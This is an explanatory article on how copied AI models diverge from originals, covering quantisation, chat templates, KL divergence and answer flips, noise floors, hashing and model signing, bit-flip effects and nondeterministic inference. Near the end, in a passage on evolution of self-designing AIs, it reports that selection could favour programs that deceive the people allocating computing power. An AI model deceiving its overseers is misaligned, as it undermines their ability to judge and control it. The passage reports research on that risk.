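# How copies of AI models differ from their originals: quantisation, distillation and partial reproduction

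## What is copied when an AI model is copied, and what counts as the same

A large language model is a program that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. Models differ mostly in their weights, the numbers learned in training that, together with the architecture, determine what a model computes. A large model has billions of weights. They are stored in files, so anyone who has the files can copy them. People do this to run a model on their own hardware, sell access to it or build a new model from it.

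Many copies are inexact on purpose. Developers usually release weights as 16-bit numbers. Quantisation rounds these numbers to a small set of values that fit in 8, 4 or even 2 bits, so the model uses less memory and often runs faster. One original can yield dozens of quantised versions. A version made by one method with one set of settings is called a build.

In distillation, a developer sends prompts to one model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, to reproduce its outputs. This neither copies nor changes the teacher's weights, which the developer may never have had. The student can differ from the teacher in size and architecture.

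In looser kinds of copying, researchers rebuild a model from a published description when its data or code is missing, or users transfer an agent's instructions and memory to a different model. Whether the result is still "the same" depends partly on what a working model contains besides its weights.

### The parts of a working model

When a user types a question into a chat program, the chat template, a fixed text format, turns the conversation into one sequence, with markers that show where the user's turn begins and where the answer should start. The tokeniser cuts that sequence into tokens (words or fragments of words) and replaces each with a number. Inference software then runs the calculation on a chip. The architecture settings set the number of layers and how they connect, and the weights are the numbers the calculation multiplies by. The result is a score for every token in the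 vocabulary, which the software converts into probabilities.

The sampling settings determine how the software chooses the next token. It can take the most probable token every time, which is known as greedy decoding, or draw one at random according to the probabilities. It then adds the new token to the sequence and starts the calculation again.

An agent, a model that acts over many steps, needs four more parts. A system prompt holds its standing instructions, a memory holds notes from earlier work, and tools let it search the web or run code. The harness is the software that connects these to the model and runs it step by step. Someone who copies only the weights therefore has one of the ten parts.

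A change in any of the other nine can alter what a perfect copy of the weights produces. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) describes an experiment in which fourteen models received the prompt "Write a metaphor about time." With the chat template in place, most answers compared time to a river or a weaver. Removing the template, without changing the weights, led to answers that also compared time to a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow.

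A model's template can also affect how often it answers correctly. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), all six models tested on a 200-question mathematics sample did worse with their own template than without it. The result may not carry over to other prompts, but the weights cannot explain it because they were the same in both conditions. *As a Language Model* (2026) makes the same comparison to separate the effects of the weights from those of the deployment format.

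Using a closely related model's template is not a neutral fix either. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) reports that four sizes of one model family come with templates that differ by four tokens where the answer begins. The experimenters kept each model's own template, reasoning that a borrowed one would give the model text that its training never included.

The effect can be very large for agents. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at its maximum reasoning effort in a plain harness that carries forward only the notes the model writes for itself. At the same effort, it scored 98.6% in a harness that also retains its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. OpenAI had an interest in the second kind of harness, which it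 had argued for in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), where an earlier model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. But ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, measured the Astra scores itself.

Such changes also happen by accident. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained that the model had got worse. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to a lower default for reasoning effort, a bug that kept discarding earlier reasoning, and a new system prompt instruction to write briefly. Anthropic says the service that runs the model was unaffected. Anthropic's evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first.

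Copies of a model are hard to count once they have separate memories and tasks. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) describe an agent that starts seventeen copies of itself to fix a home internet connection. They ask whether the law should see one actor, because all eighteen began identical, or eighteen, because each has its own job. In their account, system prompts and accumulated memories help form an agent's goals, so identical weights alone don't determine how many actors there are.

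### Three standards of sameness

The strictest standard is that every bit in the copy's files matches the original's. Checking this takes little computation, since comparing short fingerprints computed from the files will reveal a difference. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, took one model from a public mirror whose weight files had the same fingerprints as the official release.

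A weaker standard is the same distribution of outputs, meaning that the copy and the original give each possible next token the same probability for any input. An even weaker standard is the same behaviour on the tasks that matter to whoever uses the copy. For example, a company that sorts customer messages into 77 categories may care only about which category the model chooses.

Identical weights guarantee the same distribution only if the template, tokeniser and architecture settings also match and the inference software does the same arithmetic in the same order. The order matters because computers round as they go, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different digits. *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* (2026) includes a test of this on Qwen3-8B, an open model. Reruns matched bit for bit when they used the same kernels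 (the low-level routines that do the arithmetic on the chip), but runs with other kernels did not.

The same distribution in turn guarantees the same behaviour, provided that the sampling settings match and, for an agent, the harness, tools and memory too. If the software draws tokens at random, even two runs of the original will differ, so "the same behaviour" means that the copy gives each answer as often as the original does. Under greedy decoding, the text itself should be identical, except where two tokens tie for first place and the software has to break the tie. Felicio found exact ties at a median of about 1% of greedy steps, because 16-bit scores are coarsely rounded.

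Two model files can have different bits and still describe the same function. For example, shuffling the internal units of a layer and reordering the next layer's weights to match changes the file but not the function. A copy can also choose the same answer as the original on every test question even though its probabilities differ throughout, or it behaves quite differently on questions outside the test.

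Careful engineers therefore check each standard separately. *BrainSurgery* (2026), which describes software for editing weights, tests a model before and after a conversion on 70 prompts. The tests count byte-identical blocks of weights, compare the raw scores, check whether 32 greedily generated tokens all match, and compare answers to 60 multiple-choice questions. A copy can fail the stricter checks and still pass the multiple-choice one.

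### How far apart two models are

When two distributions are close but unequal, the usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For an original with probabilities P and a copy with probabilities Q it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

where the sum runs over all possible answers or tokens x. The unit is the nat. The value is zero only when the two distributions are equal.

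Take a question with two possible answers, to which the original gives probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48. In the copy these become 0.48 and 0.52:

0.52 · ln(0.52/0.48) + 0.48 · ln(0.48/0.52) ≈ 0.003 nats

The divergence is tiny, yet the top answer has changed. Now take a question on which the original gives 0.95 and 0.05 and the copy 0.85 and 0.15:

0.95 · ln(0.95/0.85) + 0.05 · ln(0.05/0.15) ≈ 0.05 nats

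This divergence is about sixteen times larger, and the top answer stays where it was. (Direction matters too. With original and copy exchanged, the second case comes to 0.07.)

*The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) reports a KL divergence of between 0.1 and 1 nat from the original for 4-bit and 3-bit builds of one small model. Such figures are averages over thousands of token positions, and they are hard to compare across texts. In mathematics problems, most tokens are near-certain and a few account for most of the divergence, so a given average corresponds to fewer changed token choices than in ordinary prose. Felicio compared 802 altered copies of 19 models. When two copies came from different models and were measured on different texts, the copy with more changed choices had the lower KL divergence in about 11% of pairs.

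The two worked cases differ in their margin, the distance between the top answer and the runner-up, which is 0.04 in the first case and 0.90 in the second. A small disturbance can swap two answers only if they are nearly level. Felicio makes this exact using total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. The top answer can change only if total variation is at least half the original's margin. In the first case, total variation is 0.04, above the threshold of 0.02, so the top answer could change, and it did. In the second, it is 0.10, below the threshold of 0.45, so the top answer had to stay the same even though the probabilities differed.

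Margins also predict fairly well which answers will change. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) reports a test on a small decision model. Given one item whose answer changed in a 4-bit version and one whose answer did not, the original's margin identified the changed item about 91% of the time. At 3 bits the figure fell to 78%, because heavier rounding starts to change answers that were less close.

A flip is a case where the copy's answer differs from the original's, or where its response gets a different label, for instance when the original refuses a request and the copy complies. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) introduced the term to research on compressed models in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, but they counted only changes from right to wrong or wrong to right. The wider definition used here also includes a change from one wrong answer to another.

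Flips need to be kept apart from the net shift, the change in an overall rate such as accuracy or refusal. Imagine a test of 100 questions on which original and copy both get 70 right:

| | Copy right | Copy wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 65 | 5 |
| Original wrong | 5 | 25 |

The net shift is zero, but ten questions have flipped, and there may be more flips among the 25 that both models got wrong, if they gave different wrong answers. In *The Illusion of Equivalency*, Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) calculate how much two equally accurate models can differ. If both have accuracy a, the share of questions that both answer correctly can range from 2a − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to a. At 70% accuracy on 100 questions, they could share as few as 40 correct answers, with 60 flips and an unchanged score.

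Real builds come nowhere near that extreme, but their gains and losses can still largely cancel out. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) put 31,275 questions to a 4-bit build of Cloudflare's Clef, a model that picks one option from a fixed list. Compared with the original, 436 answers went from right to wrong, 430 from wrong to right, and 134 from one wrong answer to another, for a net loss of six correct answers.

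A flip rate does not show how much accuracy a copy has gained or lost. Felicio compared two ways of pruning a model (setting some of its weights to zero). On a set of mathematics problems, the two pruned copies had about the same KL divergence from the original and nearly the same flip rate, but one lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8. Describing a copy therefore requires both a measure of its distance from the original, such as KL divergence or flip rate, and a measure of its quality, such as accuracy.

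### Why every comparison needs a noise floor

Suppose a quantised copy answers 20 of 2,400 questions differently from the original. Rounding may be the cause, or about as many answers may change whenever somebody restarts the server. The 20 changes are hard to interpret until someone has measured the noise floor, which is the difference between runs or copies that ought to be equivalent.

Blagojevich and Sunderland counted how many of 2,400 answers changed for two sizes of Clef. Restarting llama.cpp, a widely used inference program, changed none. Restarting vLLM, another such program, with identical settings changed 0 to 22, depending on the build. Running the unquantised model in different software, with a different number of requests processed together, or with a different kernel changed 6 to 16. The 4-bit builds changed far more, 84 to 139.

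One 8-bit build of the smaller model flipped 21 answers, about as many as the noisiest vLLM restart. But that build ran in llama.cpp, where restarts changed nothing, so the flips come from the rounding. The relevant noise floor is therefore the one for the same software and build. One repeat may not be enough to measure it, because three starts of the same 4-bit build of the larger model differed by 4 answers in one pairing and by 22 in each of the other two. All these figures come from one type of machine and one model family, and other hardware could well behave differently.

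KL divergence also has a floor. In the Qwen3-8B test, changing only the kernels produced a divergence of 0.17 to 0.22 nats per 768-token sequence, or less than 0.0003 nats per token. That is far below the divergence of a typical 4-bit build, but enough to mask that of a very faithful copy.

To measure how much results vary between training runs for a student model, or any copy that involves new training, the developer has to train it again, changing only the random seed, which sets things like the order of the training data. Restarting a server does not show this variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares retraining to measuring one object twice to learn how precise the ruler is. The usual error bar does not include variation from retraining because it reflects only which questions happened to be in the test. On a 1,000-question benchmark, the error bar was about 3.4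 percentage points either way, and the variation from retraining was roughly twice as large.

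## Copying a weight file bit for bit

Only a bit-identical copy needs no noise floor, because two files either match in every bit or they don't. Making one is routine, even though weight files are so long that a few copying errors would be unsurprising.

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* shows one of Meta's Llama 3.1 models listed at 131.43 GB in NGC, NVIDIA's online model catalogue. If those are binary gigabytes, the size is about 141 billion bytes, enough for 70.6 billion weights at 16 bits each. Rounding to 70 billion weights gives about 1.1 trillion bits (70 × 10⁹ × 16).

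After training, the publisher packages the files and uploads them to the catalogue. A user downloads them to a disk, and inference software loads them into the memory of a GPU, the chip that runs the model. Each step writes all 1.1 trillion bits again.

### Errors per copy, and how a hash catches them

If each of L bits has the same small probability u of being copied wrongly, a copy contains L·u wrong bits on average, and the chance that it contains none is about e^(−Lu). *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (Wen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical range of 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹ errors per bit for data-centre memory that already has error correction. At those rates, a copy of this file would contain between 1.1 and 11 wrong bits on average. About one copy in three would be perfect at the lower rate, and about one in 70,000 at the higher rate.

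These error rates are for working memory and have no stated time period, so the calculation shows the scale of the problem but does not predict errors in downloads. Disks and network links have their own error rates, but they also check data in small pieces and repair or resend any that fail.

The user can check the finished file by computing its fingerprint with a hash function and comparing it with the original's. SHA-256, a common choice for model files, starts from a fixed 256-bit state. It processes the file 512 bits at a time, scrambling each block into the state, and outputs the final state as the fingerprint. The same file gives the same fingerprint on any computer. Changing one bit of the file changes the state from that point on, and with it about half of the fingerprint's bits.

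The user computes the fingerprint of the downloaded file and compares it with the publisher's. A corrupted file passes only if it has the same fingerprint as the original. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible fingerprints, and as far as anyone knows SHA-256 spreads files over them as if at random. The chance that a random corruption passes is therefore 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 9 × 10⁻⁷⁸. If someone had tested a billion corrupted files every second since the Big Bang, the chance that any had passed would be about 4 × 10⁻⁵¹.

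A failed check does not show where the error is, so the user has to fetch the data again. At the higher error rate, a user who could only retry the whole file would need about 70,000 attempts. If the file is split into 141,000 one-megabyte pieces, each with its own hash, about 11 pieces fail and the user fetches only those again.

### How memory repairs errors

Fetching data again would be too slow for a chip that reads its memory constantly, so memory uses error-correcting codes, which add a few extra bits that the hardware uses to find and correct errors. The simplest extra bit is a parity bit, which the hardware sets so that the number of ones in a group is even. If one bit flips, the number becomes odd, which shows that there is an error but not which bit is wrong.

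Several parity bits computed over overlapping groups can locate a single flipped bit. A code with four data bits and three parity bits has seven positions, numbered in binary from 001 to 111. The first check covers every position whose first digit is 1, the second every position whose second digit is 1, and the third every position whose third digit is 1. If the bit at position 101 flips, the first and third checks fail and the second passes. Writing 1 for each failure and 0 for each pass gives 101, the position of the error, and the hardware flips that bit back.

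*RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPU memory has 16 check bits for every 256 bits of data. The usual error-correcting code corrects any single flipped bit in such a block and detects any two. It also detects about 99.6% of larger errors but can't repair them. One Reed–Solomon code, which works on groups of bits, uses the same 16 check bits to repair any damage within a single 8-bit group, but it detects only about 86.8% of errors that spread over several groups.

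When the hardware detects an error that it can't repair, the job usually stops. Meta counted 72 interruptions of this kind in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, or one every 18 hours. Other errors go unnoticed. Memory codes can miss three or more flips in one block, and *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) points out that they don't protect against mistakes in the arithmetic itself. Google reported disruptions from such silent corruption every week or two while it trained its Gemini models. But these figures come from thousands of chips computing for weeks, and the risk in loading one file is far lower.

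### What a signature adds, and what it leaves open

A hash can reveal accidental changes to a file, but it doesn't protect against someone who can replace both the file and the hash published next to it. For that, the publisher needs a digital signature. A signing program creates the signature from the hash and a private key, which the publisher keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key, which the publisher shares openly, can confirm that the signature belongs to that hash, but creating a valid signature for a different hash requires the private key.

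*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) for signing models. The publisher writes a manifest that lists every file in the model with its hash, then signs the whole manifest with a single signature. The signature is stored in a separate file, so the model's own files don't change.

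The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) describes how a user checks a signed model. The user decides whether to trust the signer, validates the signature and extracts the expected hashes from the manifest. A program then recomputes the hash of each file on the disk, and every hash must match the expected one. For large models, computers can hash the files in parallel, and a user who needs only some of the files can check just those.

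The manifest covers the settings and the tokeniser as well as the weights. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates this on a small IBM model. After the model is signed, deleting only config.json, a configuration file, makes verification fail even though the weights are intact. If the publisher signed each file separately, someone could also combine the weights of one version with the tokeniser of another, and both files would pass.

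Publishers can sign a model with their own long-term key or use Sigstore, a service that spares them from guarding a private key for years. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains the procedure. The training system proves its identity and receives a certificate that is valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a public log. Users can still verify the model after the certificate expires, and a company can watch the log for models that an insider has signed in its name.

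A valid signature shows that nobody changed the files between signing and checking, but it doesn't rule out earlier changes. NVIDIA signs models just before it publishes them, so if an insider altered the weights between training and packaging, the altered model would carry a valid signature. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore recommends signing at the end of training as well as at publication. For the Llama model, NVIDIA's signature ties the files to NVIDIA's catalogue but doesn't show whether they match what Meta released.

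Signing also doesn't guarantee that a model performs well, treats people fairly or withstands attack. The weights may have been faulty before anyone hashed them. Altenbernd and colleagues injected arithmetic faults into training runs of a 60-million-parameter model and compared them with fault-free runs from the same seed. The faults changed the final weights in every run, although in most cases the model's error on test text stayed close to normal. A publisher could sign such weights and distribute exact copies of them.

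A signature does not show that the signed model is the one answering requests. A company can download the Llama files, verify them, and then serve its customers a 4-bit build or a different model. The customer receives only text and cannot inspect the company's files, so the customer has to test the answers to find out which model is running.

Even if the company is honest, the check covers only the files on disk. The Coalition for Secure AI advises running it immediately before loading the model into memory, so it misses any bits that flip afterwards. In *LM-Fix*, Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues (2025) propose catching these flips by regularly giving the running model a fixed test input and comparing the numbers from its last layer with stored ones. Their software detected more than 94% of single flips and slowed the model by about 1% to 8%. The comparison is exact, so it works only where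 the same input gives the same digits every time, and the Qwen3-8B test showed that a change of kernels alone can alter them.

### What a flipped bit does to a model

Models like this one usually store weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16. It has one sign bit s, eight exponent bits that together encode a number e, and seven mantissa bits m, which hold the digits after the binary point. The value is

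x = (−1)ˢ × 2^(e−127) × 1.m

The damage from a flip depends on which of these bits it hits. Take a weight of 0.015625, which is 2⁻⁶:

| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.015747 |
| Highest mantissa bit | 0.023438 |
| Sign bit | −0.015625 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.007813 |
| Highest exponent bit | 5.3 × 10³⁶ |

Ko and colleagues derive general limits on how much a bit flip can change a value. A mantissa flip changes it by at most half its size, and a sign flip changes it by twice its size. Flipping exponent bit p, counted from zero at the low end, multiplies or divides the value by 2 to the power 2ᵖ. For the highest exponent bit, p = 7, the factor is 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸. That bit is zero in every number smaller than 2 in size, which includes nearly all weights, so flipping it almost always makes the weight enormous.

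One bit in 16 is a highest exponent bit. At 1.1 to 11 random errors per copy, an unchecked copy of the Llama file would have a 7% to 50% chance of containing at least one flipped highest exponent bit.

Ko and colleagues tested whether a single flipped bit can ruin a model by deliberately flipping bits in Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, and giving it a four-way multiple-choice test where guessing scores 25%. They ran 100 trials at each error rate. When they flipped only highest exponent bits, at an average of 1.5 flips per trial, the model's score fell to about the level of guessing in 10 trials. At an average of 0.15 flips per trial, this happened in one trial. At that rate, about 14 of the 100 trials would have had any flip at all, and only about one would have had two or more. The collapse therefore probably came from a single flip, as Ko and colleagues conclude, while most of the other flips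 did no visible harm. Errors in sign and mantissa bits made no significant difference until they were at least about a million times more frequent.

This is weaker evidence about corrupted files than it seems, because over 99% of the flipped bits were in activations, the intermediate results of the calculation, rather than in weights. Ko and colleagues flipped bits in both, but the test involved about 156 billion activations and only one billion weights.

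Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped one bit per trial in either a weight or an activation, using three models of 3.8 to 8.5 billion weights and thirteen tasks. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, the models averaged 42.4% without faults, 40.2% with a flip in an activation while the model was reading the prompt, and 38.2% with a flip in a weight. A wrong activation may affect only one step, whereas a wrong weight enters the calculation of every later token. In a corrupted file, a wrong weight would stay wrong for as long as anyone used the copy.

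Across all thirteen tasks, a single flip lowered average accuracy by at most about 5 points. This is compatible with the collapses in the other experiment, because the average includes many harmless flips and a few ruinous ones. When Huang and colleagues sorted activation flips by bit position, one model answered 62.8% of yes-or-no questions correctly after flips in the highest exponent bit, at least 80% after flips in any other position, and 84% without faults. These tests used float16, which has five exponent bits. Among the formats they compared, models recovered worst with bfloat16, which has eight exponent bits, and best with quantised integers.

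Wen and colleagues flipped bits only in weights, at rates from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁴ per bit, and examined the bad answers that resulted. At low rates, most were fluent text with faulty reasoning. At high rates, the models produced meaningless strings of tokens. On programming tasks the change was abrupt, and above 10⁻⁹ every corrupted answer was meaningless. The low end of the range is thinly tested, because a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has about 0.1 flips per trial at 10⁻¹², so the ten trials at that rate would contain about one flip in total. Still, the fluent failures are more troublesome for users, who could easily mistake them for the ordinary errors of a mediocre model.

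If most flips are harmless, memory may not need to restore every bit. Ko and colleagues propose using the 16 check bits to protect only the rough size of each number. When a number falls outside its range, the hardware replaces it with a typical value from the right range. One version of this method handles up to 64 damaged bits per block, and it kept Llama-3.2-1B working at an error rate of 10⁻⁶. The repaired copy still works, but it is no longer bit-identical to the original.

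### Copies of copies

If people copy the Llama file from one another instead of from the publisher, without checks, each copy inherits the errors of the one before and adds its own. At the memory error rates above, the thousandth copy in a row would have between 1,100 and 11,000 wrong bits, 70 to 700 of them in the highest exponent bit of a weight.

Evolutionary theory has a condition for when a sequence can survive this kind of copying. It goes back to the chemist Manfred Eigen, who studied self-copying molecules in the early 1970s. Let a master sequence have L sites, each with probability u of a copying error, and let the master reproduce σ times as fast as its mutants. The probability of a perfect copy is Q = (1 − u)ᴸ ≈ e^(−Lu). If mutants hardly ever turn back into the master, the master's share of the population settles at

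(σQ − 1) / (σ − 1)

This is above zero only if σQ is greater than 1, which amounts to

u < ln σ / L

The right-hand side is the error threshold. If the error rate is lower, selection makes up for the copies of the master that errors destroy. If it is higher, the master disappears even though it is the fittest sequence in the population.

The Llama file has an L of 1.1 trillion. If people copy the intact version twice as often as damaged ones, the threshold is ln 2 / (1.1 × 10¹²), or about 6 × 10⁻¹³ errors per bit. All the memory error rates are above that. To survive at 10⁻¹², the intact version would need a threefold copying advantage, and at 10⁻¹¹ an advantage of about 70,000. This calculation treats every flip as damage, which is too strict for a language model. If only each weight's highest exponent bit mattered, L would be 70 billion and the threshold about 10⁻¹¹, though small errors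 in the other bits would still accumulate.

Checking each copy removes the problem by raising Q directly. If everyone who copies the file compares the copy's SHA-256 fingerprint with the original's and discards any copy that doesn't match, fewer than one accepted copy in 10⁷² would be wrong, even if 70,000 bad copies came before each good one. File length then hardly matters, except that longer files need more retries. Errors also can't build up over generations, because the thousandth copy has to match the same fingerprint as the first.

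This is why digital replicators need not mutate. Their designers can make undetected errors as rare as they like by adding a few more check bits. This assumes that everyone runs the check and gets the fingerprint from a reliable source. If a self-copying program carried its own checking code, an error could disable that code, and all later copies would go unchecked. Having someone else verify a signature guards against this.

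Exact copying prevents only accidental variation, however. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, begins with the standard biological model, in which each type has a fitness f, the rate at which it reproduces. When copying is exact, average fitness rises in each generation by

Var(f) / ⟨f⟩

where Var(f) is the variance of fitness in the population and ⟨f⟩ is its average. So selection still acts on a population of different models that people copy perfectly. The popular ones spread until only the fittest are left. The variance is then zero, and evolution stops unless something new comes in.

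Developers constantly make new versions of AI models by fine-tuning and quantising existing ones or training new ones on their outputs, and users choose which versions to keep copying. Harris goes further and models AI systems that design their own successors. Random mutation is replaced by a branching tree of programs, in which each program determines how likely each possible successor is. Humans control fitness by deciding how much computing power each program's descendants get.

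Fitness does not necessarily rise in this model, because a program may design successors worse than itself. But Harris proves that fitness converges to the highest reachable value if it has an upper limit and every program has some fixed chance of reproducing a "locked" copy of itself. On this account, faithful copying can help evolution, because a good version survives while its successors vary.

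The fittest version may not be the one that serves people best. If people allocate computing power by their own judgement and deceiving them improves a program's chances, selection in the model favours deception as well as usefulness. Harris suggests relying on objective tests instead of human judgement. The mathematical model describes a simplified world in which AI systems neither communicate nor adapt to human behaviour, so it does not show how fast real systems would change.

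## The same weights on different machines

A model can give different answers to the same prompt even when every bit of its weight file has been verified. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports a test of Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, an open model with 235 billion weights. The model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and wrote 1,000 tokens each time. It used greedy decoding, which involves no random draws, but still produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

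In one experiment, all 1,000 texts a model generated were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City", and the larger group split again later. When the experimenters replaced some of the arithmetic kernels and repeated the test, all 1,000 texts were identical. The weights were the same throughout, and the differences can be explained without faults in physical memory.

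### From rounding to a different text

A computer rounds after each addition. In bfloat16, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, give an example with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1:

- Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which is more than halfway to the next number and rounds up to 1.0078.
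- Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds back to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds back to 1.

Longer sums can give more different results, depending on the order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals.

A language model adds up thousands of products for each number it calculates, and the order of addition depends on how busy the server is. Servers group requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch, because processing them together is faster. A large batch has enough work for every core of the chip, so each core can compute whole sums. In a small batch some cores would be idle, so the software splits each long sum into pieces, gives them to different cores and adds up the partial results. This changes the order of addition, so the last digits can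 differ. A user's answer can therefore change with the number of other people's requests, though not with their content.

The calculation that produces a model's answer normally adds numbers in an order that doesn't depend on which of the GPU's parallel threads finishes first. When Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was the same to the last bit. Some GPU programs do add each thread's result to the total as soon as it is ready, so the order varies unpredictably from run to run. Yuan and colleagues attribute the order to thread scheduling, and Thinking Machines Lab quotes their passage as an example of this common explanation. A server that receives exactly the same requests in the same batches will give the same answers. It seems unpredictable to each user only because the user can't see or control the other requests.

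*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that repeated runs matched bit for bit when they used the same inputs, chip type, software, number format and division of the model across chips. The experimenters traced an exception to particular kernels that unpack quantised weights. Parallel hardware therefore doesn't by itself make results vary, and programmers can get repeatable answers by fixing the order of addition.

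Differences in the last digits usually don't change the text. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, changes in hardware and batch size typically moved the probability of the top token by a few tenths of a percentage point in bfloat16. A shift that small can change which token is most likely only when the top two are very close. In one of their examples, the model gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64% in another, so greedy decoding chose a different word. That shift, of about three points, was unusually large.

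Each token depends on all the text before it, so one changed token can change everything that follows. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through an 8-billion-weight Llama model one at a time, then again on a server that was handling other requests. The two outputs for each request often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs diverged again almost immediately.

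### How much accuracy changes

Yuan and colleagues tested four models of 7 or 8 billion weights. Two were reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, and two were ordinary chat models. They ran each model on five mathematics and programming tests, using greedy decoding, in every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts (two or four) and three batch sizes (8, 16 or 32 requests), which made twelve settings.

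The largest effect was on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. In bfloat16, the accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the twelve settings. A standard deviation that large means the model solved at least six more of the 30 problems in its best setting than in its worst. The length of its answers also varied, with an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens per problem.

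This is an extreme case, because each problem in such a small test is worth 3.3 points. The two chat models varied by less than 2 points on AIME'24. On the other four tests, the standard deviation was between 0.4 and 2.3 points for all four models. Reasoning models vary more because they write much longer answers and often give two candidates for the next token nearly equal probability.

Storing more digits greatly reduces these differences. Float16 uses as many bits as bfloat16 but keeps ten digits after the binary point instead of seven, and 32-bit numbers keep 23. For the same reasoning model on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, at least two of the twelve answers differed on 99.6% of problems in bfloat16, 86% in float16 and only a few percent at 32 bits. The first difference came after about 65 tokens on average in bfloat16 and about 395 in float16. On AIME'24, the 32-bit answers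 were identical in all twelve settings. But 32-bit calculation takes about twice as much memory and time as 16-bit.

Most of these changes have no consistent direction. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-30B-A3B on 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load, with the same weights on the same machine. The text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33 (2.5%), but accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%.

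A single greedy run on 30 problems is a poor way to compare two copies. Yuan and colleagues recommend either calculating in 32-bit precision or averaging many runs with random sampling. With 16 sampled runs per problem on AIME'24, their most variable model's score still had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across settings. With 64 runs, this fell to 0.4 points.

### Batch-invariant kernels

The kernels that made all 1,000 Feynman texts identical are batch-invariant, meaning they add the numbers for a request in the same order whatever else is in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab had to rewrite three operations, the only ones that involve long sums. One is normalisation, which rescales the numbers between layers. Each core now always handles a whole sum, even if other cores are idle. Another is matrix multiplication, which now uses one fixed kernel configuration for every batch size and is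 about 20% slower than with NVIDIA's standard routines.

Attention, the operation that combines information from earlier tokens, is harder to make batch-invariant. With a long text and a small batch, leaving the sums whole would be very slow, so the software has to split them. Ordinary kernels choose the number of pieces based on how many cores are free, so they might cut 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of the pieces, so the cuts fall in the same places at any load. It would cut the same 1,000 tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

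The first version was slow. Generating 1,000 short texts with an 8-billion-weight model took 26 seconds with ordinary vLLM and 55 seconds with the new kernels, or 42 after an improvement to attention. The developers of SGLang, another popular inference program, soon built on this work to add a deterministic mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of 34% and recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. In 50 trials, one test prompt produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode, while each test prompt produced only one in deterministic mode.

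A single request that needs a reproducible answer can slow down every other request in its batch. Gond and colleagues measured 931 tokens per second for a batch of 11 ordinary requests in SGLang. When one of the 11 needed a reproducible answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels that make this possible, and speed fell to 415. Their alternative, LLM-42, generates text with the fast kernels and periodically recalculates recent tokens in batches of a fixed size. If a token differs, the software discards it and everything after it, then continues from the last match. Only requests that need reproducible answers get this check, and more than half of them never had any tokens discarded.

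Fixing the batch size is another way to avoid special kernels. *CoRun* (2026) describes a system that pads each batch to a set size, so that ordinary kernels always add in the same order. The system handled 15% to 324% more work than batch-invariant kernels. A similar method in *BlockLock* (2026) added 5.4% to 6.9% to vLLM's running time, while vLLM's own batch-invariant mode more than doubled it.

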